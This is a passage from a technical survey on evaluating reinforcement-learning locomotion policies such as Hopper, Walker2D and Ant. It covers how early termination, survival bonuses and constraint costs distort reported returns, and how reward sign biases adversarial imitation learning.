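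This solution assumes that the hopper that fell would have earned as much as the other one from step 201 onwards, which nobody observed. The assumption is generous if its gait was deteriorating before the fall. A more cautious evaluator can split the gap only up to the last step that both policies reach in enough episodes, say 20, and report the rest separately as reward from steps that one policy rarely reached.

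The average m(t) is also unreliable when few episodes reach step t. If three episodes out of 100 reach step 900, m(900) is an average over only those three, which probably had easy starts. This survivor bias makes the weaker policy's late behaviour look better than it is. Comparing rewards only on starts where the robots under both policies are still up removes some of the bias.

### What a missing step is worth

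The survival part depends on the zero point of the reward. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c × (L_A − L_B) to the survival part and leaves the behaviour part as it was, whichever weights the evaluator uses. With CQL's policy against ATAC's, the behaviour part is 465 points under any survival bonus, while the survival part changes as follows:

| Survival bonus | Survival part | Survival's share of the gap |
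|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | −298 | not meaningful |
| 0 | 1,084 | 70% |
| 1 (standard) | 1,637 | 78% |
| 5 | 3,848 | 89% |

With a bonus of −2.5, the survival part is negative because the average step costs points.

Kitagawa's split does not have this problem because the shares of each population's age groups add up to one, so a constant added to every death rate cancels out. The values of S(t) add up to the mean episode length, which differs between policies, so a constant added to every reward does not cancel out.

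An evaluator who reports a survival part has to justify counting a step that never happened as zero. This is easy for distance, since a robot that has fallen covers no ground. Setting the survival bonus to zero and dividing the return by 125 points per metre gives the distance travelled, which is 12.4 metres shorter for CQL's policy than for ATAC's. Survival accounts for 8.7 metres of this difference and behaviour for 3.7. Most readers will also find metres more meaningful than points.

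Zero is harder to defend if a fall does damage, because a broken robot is worse than a robot that has merely stopped. One option is to charge a fixed cost for each fall and report it as a separate part:

fall cost part = cost per fall × (share of B's episodes that fall − share of A's that fall)

This separates the damage a fall causes from the reward lost afterwards. The evaluator still has to decide how large a penalty to give a fall, but readers can see the figure and substitute their own.

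### The gain from a repair

The survival part equals the number of points a developer would gain by stopping the falls only if stopping them changes nothing else and the split uses the right weights.

Of the two ATAC policies trained on the medium Hopper data, the one trained on zero rewards is slower but scores 299 points more than the one trained on true rewards. With averaged weights, it gains 615 points from survival and loses 316 on behaviour, so each part is larger than the total difference.

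A developer might try to stop the faster policy from falling. If it could last the whole episode at its present speed, it would gain about 650 points. But it may fall because it moves so fast. If the only way to keep it upright is to slow it to the other policy's speed, it would gain 299 points, less than half as much. The split is the same in both cases, because it attributes every point lost after a fall to survival, even if the policy's speed caused the fall.

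Social scientists have the same difficulty with wage and health gaps. In *Disparity Analysis*, Opacic distinguishes a descriptive approach, which divides up an existing gap, from a prescriptive one, which considers how the gap would change if someone intervened. The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder method is descriptive. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender differences in the UK, contrasts it with mediation analysis, in which researchers assume that one factor affects the outcome through another. The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder method doesn't require that assumption. In Hopper, speed plausibly does lead to falls, but finding out how much requires an experiment, such as training policies to hold several fixed speeds and measuring the hazard at each.

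The parts always add up to the gap, even if the zero point is badly chosen or the two policies have nothing in common, so this doesn't show that the split is meaningful either. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in the working-paper version of *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, quote Kitagawa's warning that a difference between two rates is unlike the variance in a regression, where adding variables "explains" more of it.

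### Bootstrap intervals

Both parts are estimates and need intervals. There are formulas for the standard errors, but they are awkward because each part multiplies quantities that vary together. The bootstrap is simpler. It imitates repeating the whole study by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the results already collected. To compare two training algorithms:

1. For each algorithm, draw as many training runs as there were originally, with replacement. Some runs will appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep all the episodes of every run drawn.
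2. Calculate S(t), m(t) and the two parts from these episodes.
3. Repeat about 2,000 times.
4. For each part, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

To compare two particular trained policies, the evaluator should draw episodes instead of runs. The evaluator should always draw whole episodes, because steps within an episode depend on one another. If both policies ran from the same starting states, the evaluator should draw starting states and keep the two episodes from each state together.

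Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few runs. If run averages follow a normal distribution, the interval for a simple mean is about 63% as wide as it should be with five runs and about 82% with ten. Resampling also cannot produce a failure that never occurred. If neither policy fell in 50 episodes, none of the 2,000 bootstrap samples will contain a fall, and the interval for the survival part will have zero width. In that case, the Wilson interval for the completion rate is a better guide.

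Published standard errors are a poor substitute for the results of individual runs. CQL's standard errors are 97 steps for mean length and about 319 points for return. If both length and return are one standard error higher, the split against ATAC becomes 1,375 points for survival and 409 for behaviour; if both are one standard error lower, it becomes 1,868 and 553. But if length is one standard error higher and return does not change, the behaviour part rises to 861 points, nearly twice the original estimate. Whether that last case is plausible depends on how closely length and return vary together across the ten runs, which separate standard errors do not show. This matters little for behaviour cloning, because its standard errors are tiny.

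### Estimating both parts from recorded data

When an evaluator cannot run a policy, for instance because it would control a medical device, off-policy evaluation can estimate the policy's return from episodes collected with other policies. Most such methods estimate only the total return, but a method that predicts termination separately from rewards can estimate both S(t) and m(t).

*Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example, a model trained on recorded episodes. It compresses the situation at each step into 16 numbers, from which it predicts the next state and the reward. For tasks such as Hopper, Walker2D and Ant, it also predicts the probability that the episode ends at that step. A separate term in the training objective rewards the model for assigning high probability to what the recordings show, whether an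 ending or a continuation. To evaluate a policy, Gao and colleagues run it inside the model for 50 simulated episodes. At each step, the episode ends at random with the predicted probability.

Gao and colleagues tested the model on 32 combinations of task and dataset, with 11 policies to evaluate in each. It was among the best methods at ranking the policies in 31 of the 32, and at estimating their returns in 15. Gao and colleagues scored only the total return, but each simulated episode has a length and a sequence of rewards, so an evaluator could calculate the survival and behaviour parts from the same 50 episodes.

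An accurate total does not guarantee accurate parts, since a model can end episodes too soon but predict rewards that are too high, and the two errors can cancel. Small errors in the predicted endings also accumulate. Suppose a policy never falls, but the model gives it a 0.1% chance of ending at each step. Only 37% of simulated episodes will then reach step 1,000, and the mean length will be 632 steps. At 3 points a step, the simulated return will be about 1,100 points too low because of falls that do not happen. Such an error is easy to make because endings are rare in the training data. In the medium Hopper recordings, episodes last 457 steps on average, so at most about 0.2% of steps are endings. Before using the model on a new policy, an evaluator should at least check that it reproduces the survival curve of the policy that made the recordings, on episodes held back from training.

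Discounting also affects the split. Gao and colleagues estimated returns with a discount factor of 0.995, under which a reward at step 500 counts for about 8% of one at the start. A hopper that earns a steady reward and falls halfway through the episode loses half its undiscounted return but only about 7.5% of its discounted return. The same falls produce a much smaller survival part with discounting. An evaluator who cares about late falls should simulate the episodes and add up the rewards without a discount.

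Methods that never simulate an episode can still provide the length-and-rate version. Fitted Q-evaluation, one of Gao and colleagues' comparison methods, learns a policy's value function from recorded steps. An evaluator can run it once with the real rewards, to estimate the return, and once with a reward of 1 for every step, to estimate the mean episode length, discounted in the same way as the return. Dividing the return by this length gives the reward per step. Both runs must distinguish falls from timeouts, as in training, or the estimated length will be wrong.

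The bootstrap works here too, but the evaluator has to resample the recorded episodes and retrain the model on each sample, which takes a lot of compute. Drawing new simulated episodes from a single trained model would capture only the randomness of the simulation and miss the model's errors.

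## Changing the test so that one failure is ruled out

Any split of recorded returns depends on assumptions about steps that never happened. With a simulator, an evaluator can replace some of those assumptions with a new test. The evaluator keeps the same policy but changes the ending rule, the score or the starting state so that one kind of failure cannot affect the result. Running the old and new tests from the same starting states makes the comparison more precise, as it does when comparing two policies.

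### Letting the episode run after a violation

The simplest change is to switch off the ending rule. According to the Farama Foundation, Hopper episodes end only at the 1,000-step limit if the user sets "terminate_when_unhealthy" to false. Every episode then has the same length, as in HalfCheetah. (Researchers who study reward learning also use fixed-horizon tasks, because an early ending can give away what the task is.)

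This test separates real falls from brief violations. A hopper that leans 12 degrees has broken the tilt limit, but it might straighten up on its next hop. Suppose a hopper is moving at 2 metres per second when it breaks the limit at step 400. The standard rule ends the episode there, with a return of about 1,200. With the rule switched off, the hopper scores about the same if it then falls and lies still, because Gymnasium gives the survival bonus only while the robot is within its limits. If it instead spends 100 steps outside the limits without moving forward and then resumes its old speed, it scores about 2,700.

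The log should therefore record when the robot first broke a limit, whether it got back within the limits, and how long that took. Averages of measures such as speed or tracking error should cover only the time up to the first violation, since otherwise they include time the robot spent on the floor.

The main weakness of this test is that it puts the policy in situations the policy never met in training. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish states a policy reaches by itself, states only other policies reach, and states no policy can reach under the rules of the task. A hopper lying flat is in the last group, because the standard rule ends the episode before the hopper can end up in that position.

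Much smaller changes can ruin a policy's performance. Witty and colleagues trained an agent on Amidar, a game where the player earns points by tracing line segments on a grid. When they started the game with one segment already filled in, the agent earned about a tenth of its usual reward, although it was at least as close to finishing the level. So if a hopper thrashes about on the ground, its behaviour there is little evidence of how well it hops.

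A robot can also earn reward on the ground. Hopper's speed term rewards sliding as well as hopping, and the fallen characters that mimed their motion clips earned some reward too. Even with early termination off, a failure to perform the skill may not show in the return. Peng and colleagues usually started training episodes at different points in the motion clip. When every episode started from the same state, the policies seemed to reach similar returns, but the backflip policy never learned to turn all the way over in the air.

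Keeping some protection against simulation errors is sensible. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026), a study of how training rules affect which robot bodies seem best, includes a test that has no lower limit on torso height but still ends an episode if the torso rises above 2 metres or three times its starting height, whichever is greater. In Hopper, the setting that stops falls from ending the episode also removes the limits of −100 and 100 on the other state entries, so the evaluator has to check the log for values outside those limits.

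The test also takes more computing time. A policy that usually falls at step 100 must be simulated for ten times as many steps per episode, and on a real robot, continuing to run after a fall could break something.

Testing recovery is fairer if the policy practised it in training. *Stubborn* (2026) trains humanoids to follow recorded movements and to get up after falling. If the robot's root height is too far from the recording, the episode may end at random at each step, with a probability chosen to give the robot 200 steps (4 seconds) on average to recover, which implies 0.5% per step. In evaluation, a fixed limit of 4 seconds would be better, because the random one would cut off about 39% of unfinished recoveries within the first 2 seconds.

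### Scoring without the survival bonus

If the survival bonus is subtracted from the score using the logged reward components, a motionless robot no longer looks competent. In Hopper, the remaining score depends almost entirely on the distance travelled.

Reda and colleagues used this kind of score to compare survival bonuses in training. They trained Walker2D, a two-legged robot, with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step, using ten random seeds for each. They always tested the policies without the bonus, so that no policy could score points just for standing.

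The default bonus of 1 produced much better test returns than a bonus of 5 or no bonus. With a bonus of 5, the robot learned to balance but never stepped forward. With no bonus, training tended to get stuck on falling forward, because a basic walking gait was too hard to discover. The policies trained on the test's own reward therefore did worse than those trained with an extra point per step.

Bonuses of 0 and 5 both led to low test returns, the first because the robot fell and the second because it stood still. Episode length distinguishes these failures, but removing the bonus from the score does not, and it can favour the fall. Without the bonus, a hopper that lunges half a metre and collapses scores about 62 points, while one that stands for the full eight seconds scores about zero. Evaluators should therefore report the score with a completion rate, or divide it by the number of steps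 to get a speed.

### Starting from another policy's states

Some policies rarely reach the later part of a task. If a humanoid always falls ten seconds into a dance, an evaluator can't tell how well it would perform the jump at twenty seconds. The evaluator can let a more competent policy perform the first part, save the position and velocity of every joint just before the jump, and start the weaker policy from that state.

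Witty and colleagues call this an "agent swap". They also describe starting from states recorded from human play, or from states reached after the policy takes a few random actions. They warn that the other agent may visit much the same states as the one under test, which would make the test too easy, and that random actions may end the episode before the test begins.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested whether agents could take over from one another partway through an episode. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms in each of four environments, 160 in total. They recorded 200 episodes per agent, kept the 100 with the highest returns, and sampled five states from each of those episodes. Other agents then took over from those states and passed if they lasted another 500 steps. They left out HalfCheetah because its episodes never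 end on a fall, so it has no standard definition of failure.

The table gives failure rates for PPO and SAC, another widely used algorithm. An agent's failure rate from its own states shows whether those states were safe for an agent that could handle them. The other columns give failure rates from states recorded by agents trained with the same algorithm but a different random seed.

| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC, another agent's states | PPO, own states | PPO, another agent's states |
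|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2D | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Agents that almost never fell when started from their own states often fell when started from another agent's, except on the four-legged Ant. Lan and colleagues watched the simulations and found that each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in its own particular posture. An agent that took over had to correct the posture first, and many fell while trying. Fall rates varied widely between pairs of agents, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points for SAC on Hopper, larger than the average rate.

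These results make a failure after a swap hard to interpret. If the humanoid lands the jump from a borrowed state, it can do the jump. If it falls, the jump may be too difficult, or the humanoid may not have coped with the unfamiliar posture. Swapping agents early in the dance as well, at a point the weaker policy handles well by itself, can help separate these explanations. If the humanoid falls just as often there, the swap is probably causing the falls.

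The evaluator also needs to know how hard the starting states are. One baseline is the competent policy's results from the same states. Another is the results of a policy trained on such starts. For example, Reda and colleagues started Walker2D with each joint at a random angle within half its range. Policies trained from the standard, nearly fixed start scored 199 on these varied starts, compared with 2,459 on the standard start. Policies trained on the varied starts scored 1,793 on them. Of the 2,260 points lost, about 670 therefore reflect harder starts and about 1,590 reflect the narrow range of starts in training.

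Lan and colleagues report that agents that survived a swap seemed to perform almost as well as the agents they replaced. In Hopper, SAC agents that survived taking over from other SAC agents averaged 1,872 points over the next 500 steps, the same as the original agents. But in Humanoid, the survival bonus makes behaviour look more similar than it is. SAC agents that survived taking over from a robust variant of PPO averaged 2,758 points, against 3,288 for the agents they replaced. The bonus of 5 points per step accounts for 2,500 of each score. Without it, the scores are 258 and 788, so the surviving agents earned only a third as much for their movement.

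### Moving the ending threshold

If a small change in the tilt limit reverses the ranking of two policies, the evaluator should know before choosing between them. The evaluator can test many limits with one set of episodes by turning the ending rule off, recording the tilt at every step, and working out afterwards when each limit would have ended the episode. This works because a hopper cannot observe the limit, so its movements before crossing it are the same whatever the limit is. The evaluator can also use old logs to test a tighter limit, but not a looser one, because those episodes stopped at the original limit.

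Here are invented results for two Hopper policies. Policy G moves at 2.3 metres per second and policy H at 1.4.

| Tilt limit (radians) | Policy G: completed | Policy H: completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12% | 85% |
| 0.15 | 35% | 88% |
| 0.20 (standard) | 61% | 89% |
| 0.30 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 90% |

At the standard limit, policy G seems much less reliable. With a limit of 0.3 radians or more, both policies complete 90% of episodes, and the robot falls in the other 10%. Policy G leans further as it runs but usually straightens up again. Completion rates that stop changing as the limit loosens are a good sign that the test is counting real falls.

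The evaluator should also plot measures of behaviour, calculated up to the first violation, against the limit. Some of these measures change simply because the limit does. If a motion-tracking episode ends when a body part is more than 0.25 metres out of place, no earlier step can have an error above that limit for that part. A limit of 1 metre allows much larger errors, so average error will often rise even though the robot moves in exactly the same way.

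A limit defined as a proportion can also be stricter for some robots than for others. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* tests each policy for 20 episodes with the lower limit at each of 50%, 20% and 0% of the torso's starting height. Robots start with their lowest point 0.15 to 0.25 metres above the floor and drop into place. If the gap is 0.2 metres, a robot whose torso is normally 1 metre high starts with it at 1.2 metres, so the 50% limit is 0.6 metres, or 60% of its normal height. For a robot whose torso is normally 0.3 metres high, the limit is 0.25 metres, or 83% of its normal height, which leaves it much less room to crouch.

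Policies may also learn to stay just inside the limit used in training, so their completion rates could fall if the test is slightly stricter. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for this by making the test limit looser than the training limit. They trained a simulated spacecraft with two arms to catch tumbling debris and stop it spinning. The training limit on the remaining spin was 0.02 radians per second, but a trial counted as a success at 0.03 or below. The policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials. Success rates at several limits would show how much that result depends on the margin.

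Changing the limit during training is a different experiment because it produces a different policy. *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (2026) trained a simulated body with muscles to copy human movements, using limits of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10 metres. At around 100 million training steps, a tighter limit gave a higher and steadier return. To compare such policies fairly, an evaluator has to test them all under the same limit or range of limits.

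### Counting violations separately

An evaluator can also make the hidden constraint explicit by giving each violation a cost and reporting the total cost separately from the return. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, which studies agents that must respect limits, commonly do this and set a budget for the expected total cost. For Hopper, each fall could have a cost of 1 and the budget could be 0.05, which would allow falls in up to 5% of episodes.

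In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) first check which methods stay within the budget and then compare returns among those that do. This sensible approach avoids having to decide how many points a violation is worth, although someone still has to set the budget.

A method designed to satisfy a constraint may still violate it. Daneshmand and colleagues tested two such methods on Go1, a four-legged robot, with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. With one of them, constrained policy optimization (CPO), the rate ended up at 0.96, so the robot fell in nearly every episode. The robot also fell more often during training with CPO than with ordinary PPO, which had no constraint.

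The results for Ant show why both numbers are necessary. Each method trained for 8 million steps with ten random seeds. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for falls and adjusts its size during training. SafeExplorer, the paper's own method, switches to a separate recovery controller when the robot leaves a safe region. The last column is the number of training steps per fall.

| Method | Final return | Falls during training | Steps per fall |
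|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 259 | 37,600 | 213 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,530 | 3,586 | 2,231 |
| CPO | 1,153 | 838 | 9,547 |
| SafeExplorer | 2,698 | 866 | 9,238 |

CPO and SafeExplorer had almost the same number of falls, but SafeExplorer's return was more than twice CPO's. PPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than CPO but over four times as many falls, so which of the two is better depends on how much a fall matters.

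SafeExplorer's figures were measured with a recovery controller helping the policy. To find out what the policy could do alone, Daneshmand and colleagues froze it and switched the controller off. On Ant, the policy still scored 3,124 with 90 falls, while PPO scored 299 with 939 falls in the same test. On Go1, SafeExplorer's return was lower without the controller, so its performance there depended partly on that help. Any system with a safety controller needs this test if the aim is to judge the learned policy rather than the whole system.

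Costs can mislead much as returns do. If episodes still end at the first violation, none can record more than one, however badly the robot would have behaved later. If they continue, longer episodes allow more time for violations, which can be corrected for by reporting violations per step or per metre travelled. An average also hides severity, since a thousand slight breaches can add the same cost as one that destroys the robot.

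### Early-terminated decision processes

Ending an episode on a violation is also a way to solve a constrained task. In Sun and colleagues' version, the agent's state includes a running total of costs, and the agent moves to the dead-end state once that total exceeds the budget.

They prove that the best policy is unchanged if the dead-end reward is low enough. A policy that stays within the budget never reaches the dead end, so its return is the same in both versions. A policy that exceeds the budget gets whatever it collected before the violation plus the dead-end reward, and a low enough dead-end reward keeps that total below the best return available within the budget. A dead-end reward of zero may not be low enough. The hopper that throws itself forward just before the time limit has already collected nearly a full episode's reward, so falling on the last step would barely reduce its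 return.

Sun and colleagues trained agents with and without early termination on versions of Hopper, Walker and Humanoid whose stated constraint is not to fall. They used TD3, a standard algorithm, and a variant that also takes recent steps into account. Both algorithms learned to move only when episodes ended on a fall. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that early termination made almost no difference to walking. Their reward compared the character with a recorded walk at every moment, which probably gave it enough guidance to learn without early termination.

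In these experiments, Sun and colleagues removed the survival bonus during training. Without early termination, every robot in their version would have collected the same bonus (1,000 points in Hopper and Walker, 5,000 in Humanoid), even if it spent the whole episode on the floor. They restored the bonus for evaluation so that readers could compare the results with earlier work. Readers of such scores need to know whether a fall ended the episode during evaluation, because if it did not, a humanoid lying on the ground could score 5,000.

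TD3 learned to walk without a survival bonus in these experiments but not in those of Reda and colleagues. The two groups used different simulators, and Reda and colleagues' reward also penalizes collisions and approaching the joint limits. Without a bonus, these penalties could make the reward for early steps negative, so that falling quickly would give a higher return. Neither group tested this explanation.

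### Violations as a chance of losing future reward

Ending every episode at the first violation works poorly when a robot has many constraints. *CaT* trains a four-legged robot with more than 60, including limits on torque, joint speed and contact force. When *CaT* cut off future rewards after any violation, the robot learned nothing, possibly because it always broke some constraint at the start of training.

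Their method instead removes a share δ of all rewards from that step onwards. For each constraint i,

δᵢ = pᵢ × min(violation of i / largest recent violation of i, 1)

and δ is the largest of the δᵢ. The maximum share pᵢ is 1 for collisions and contact forces, and rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other constraints. Suppose a robot breaks a torque limit by half the largest recent amount when pᵢ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125, and it keeps 87.5% of its future reward. After ten such steps in a row, it keeps about 26%. The simulation carries on throughout, so the robot can learn to correct the violation.

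*CaT* reports success and violations separately. The researchers tested three versions on a real robot that had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk up a slope and get onto a platform. Each version had 160 attempts, spread over four training runs. Two versions applied rules about walking style only on flat ground. One of these rewarded the robot for following a speed command, and the other treated the command as a constraint.

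| Version | Obstacles crossed | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Style rules on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |
| Speed command as reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed command as constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |

The version that treated the speed command as a constraint crossed more obstacles than the version that treated it as a reward, but exceeded the torque limit for more than three times as long. Most of the difference in success came from climbing the stairs sideways, where the constraint version succeeded in 85% of trials and the reward version in 42.5%. The robot trained with the reward version often did not try to climb. Staying at the foot of the stairs puts little strain on the motors, so a low violation rate can indicate poor behaviour, just as a full-length episode can for a hopper that stands still.

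Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues found a problem with *CaT*'s formula in tasks with several phases. The formula divides each violation by the largest recent one anywhere in the task. If a spacecraft exceeds a speed limit by up to 0.5 metres per second while approaching debris, exceeding it by 0.01 metres per second while holding the debris produces only 2% of the maximum penalty. They solved this by giving the holding phase a stricter constraint with its own scale. An evaluator can avoid the same problem by reporting violations separately for each phase.

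Milosevic and colleagues give a general theory for training methods that reduce future reward after a violation. At each step, a probability α of continuing multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor. In their experiments,

α = e^(−λ × violation)

where λ sets how much violations matter. A step without a violation has α = 1 and changes nothing. With λ = 0.2, the value they used for simulated humans with muscles, a violation of size 1 gives α ≈ 0.82.

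In this theory, a survival bonus, meaning a constant added to every reward, adds that constant times the probability of survival to the scaled objective. Survival means that none of the random draws has ended the process by a randomly chosen time. Adding a constant to Hopper's reward has the same effect, with mean episode length in place of the probability of survival. The humans with muscles received 1 minus their effort at each step, so the 1 already rewarded survival and no further bonus was necessary.

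A policy can have a high probability of survival and still have a high total cost. Suppose two policies have no violations in 90% of episodes. In the other 10%, the violations add up to 50 for one policy and 500 for the other. With λ = 0.2, both have a survival probability of almost exactly 90%, because a total of 50 already makes survival very unlikely, but their average costs are 5 and 50. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large and identify a special case in which survival does determine cost.

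They therefore measured cost directly on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of tasks with a cost budget of 25. In a navigation task called PointGoal, neither of their two methods met the budget after 1 million training steps. After 3 million, one had an average cost of 23.3, which is within the budget, but the standard deviation was 11.4, so some individual results were probably above it.

All these methods change the reward during training, so their training returns are unsuitable for evaluation. Milosevic and colleagues, for example, add a constant to the rewards in Safety Gymnasium during training but report the original ones. The evaluator also has to use physical measurements of violations. In *CaT*, the same δ can stand for a large violation early in training and a small one later, because δ is scaled to recent violations. If violations never stop the simulation, an episode can run to full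 length even after a fall, so the evaluator has to record falls separately.

### Choosing a test

The table also includes two methods from earlier sections, paired starts and training on wrong rewards.

| Question | Test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot recover after breaking a limit? | Let the episode continue | Share of violations followed by recovery, and time taken |
| Is the robot scoring points for standing still? | Remove the survival bonus from the score | Speed or distance, with the completion rate |
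| Can the policy handle a stage it rarely reaches? | Start from a competent policy's states, both early and late in the task | Completion rate from each point, next to the competent policy's |
| Does the result depend on the exact limit? | Apply several limits to the same recorded runs | Completion rate and behaviour at each limit |
| How many violations come with the return? | Give violations an explicit cost | Return, violations per step, and falls |
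| Does the policy depend on a safety controller? | Switch the controller off | Return and falls with and without it |
| Which policy moves better when neither falls? | Run both from the same starts | Difference in behaviour on starts that both survive, and how many there were |
| Did a good score require the reward? | Train again on wrong rewards | Scores with the true and wrong rewards |

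## Reward learning and imitation: when the ending condition gives the task away

Some methods get no reward from the task and have to infer the goal from an expert's demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of clips. Researchers usually test them on tasks like Hopper by hiding the reward during training and then measuring the return of the finished policy, but they often leave the ending rule in place. If a fall ends the episode, the agent learns to stay up from any positive reward per step, whatever its source. A high return may then show only that the inferred reward was positive.

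*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Giving the agent a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive and 0 when it dies is enough for a high score, because keeping the ball in play also knocks out bricks.

### Two rewards with opposite signs

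Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two networks together. The first, the discriminator, looks at single steps, some from the expert's demonstrations and some from the policy in training, and estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert. The second is the policy, which earns more reward for steps that look like the expert's. Researchers commonly turn D into a reward in one of two ways:

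positive form = −log(1 − D)

negative form = log(D)

Another method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses the sum of the two.

| D | Positive form | Negative form | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three increase with D, so they all favour expert-like steps. But D and 1 − D lie between 0 and 1, so their logarithms are never above zero. The positive form is therefore never below zero, and the negative form is never above it.

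*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that these algorithms implicitly assign zero reward to all the time after an episode ends. The positive form of the reward therefore encourages the agent to prolong episodes, and the negative form encourages it to end them.

They illustrate the first case with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. Suppose the policy goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. In the positive form, the rewards for these steps are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. Without discounting, the expert's route earns 1.79 and the detour earns 2.48, so the policy gets more reward by not imitating the expert.

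### A hopper trained without demonstrations

To test the effect of the reward's sign alone, Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper policy with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 at every step, so the positive form of the reward was a constant 0.69 per step. Without any demonstrations, the policy reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and more than behaviour cloning achieved.

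A hopper earns the same return by standing still for a full episode. A constant reward does not depend on movement, so "a third of expert performance" may include almost no forward movement.

Imitation with a trained discriminator can do much better, but the sign of the reward still matters. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) trained GAIL with several reward forms, using five demonstrations per task. In the table, a score of 1 is about the expert's level.

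| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive form | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Negative form | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Sum of both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| e^D | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Every form works in HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early, but only the positive form works in the other three tasks. The sum can take either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues explain that it starts out mostly negative because a discriminator easily recognises the clumsy steps of an untrained policy. The agent may therefore learn to end its episodes before it learns anything else.

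The last row shows that a positive sign is not enough. The reward e^D always lies between 1 and 2.72, so a step that looks nothing like the expert's still earns over a third of the maximum. Wang suspects that this guaranteed minimum reward harms early learning. It resembles the survival bonus of 5 under which Walker2D learned to balance but never to step forward. The positive form's expert-level score on Hopper is about three times what the constant reward achieved, so the robot presumably learned to move forward from the demonstrations.

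### Learning a reward for the end of the episode

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), the method Kostrikov and colleagues propose, replaces the implicit zero with a learned value. When an episode terminates, the algorithm adds a step into an "absorbing state", which the agent can never leave. An extra entry in the state vector marks it with a 1, and all the other entries are zero. The discriminator sees absorbing states from both the expert's episodes and the policy's, and it scores them like any other state. The return from the last real step onwards becomes

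reward for the last step + γ / (1 − γ) × reward in the absorbing state

With γ = 0.99, the absorbing state's reward counts 99 times. (Kostrikov and colleagues found this formula less stable in practice than letting the value function learn the same quantity step by step.)

If the expert hopper never falls, absorbing states appear only in the policy's episodes, and the discriminator learns to give them a low D. With the negative form of the reward, a fall then leads to a large penalty at every later step, so the policy can no longer avoid penalties by falling. In a task where the expert ends the episode by reaching a goal, the discriminator treats the absorbing state as expert-like, and finishing gives a higher return than wandering.

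Kostrikov and colleagues tested the second case on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible. With the positive form and no absorbing state, the arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but it learned quickly with DAC.

A much larger study supports the diagnosis. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In five of these tasks, better behaviour makes episodes longer, and there the positive form of the reward did much better than the others without an absorbing state, but not with one. Orsini and colleagues conclude that without the absorbing state, much of the learning came from the sign of the reward rather than from imitation.

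### When episodes can end in several ways

DAC uses the same absorbing state for every ending, so it does not distinguish good endings from bad ones. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested this in small grid worlds. In Empty, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success. In DistShift, the episode ends at the goal or in lava. They also trained agents on constant rewards, which contain no information from the demonstrations.

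| Reward | Empty | GoToDoor | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, +0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant, −0.69 | 100% | 38% | 65% |
| Positive form | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative form | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| DAC | 100% | 26% | 76% |
| Sum of both forms | 100% | 97% | 97% |

A perfect score in Empty is no evidence of imitation, because an agent trained only to stop losing points would also have to find the goal. In GoToDoor, DAC's 26% is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. Jena and colleagues used their own version of DAC, which learned slowly, and only three training runs per method, so the ending condition may not explain the whole shortfall.

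They call the sum a "neutral" reward, and it did best in all three grid worlds. In Wang's experiments, the same formula failed on three of the four locomotion tasks. A reward form that suits one kind of ending can therefore fail on another, and a ranking of algorithms can depend on which tasks the researchers chose.

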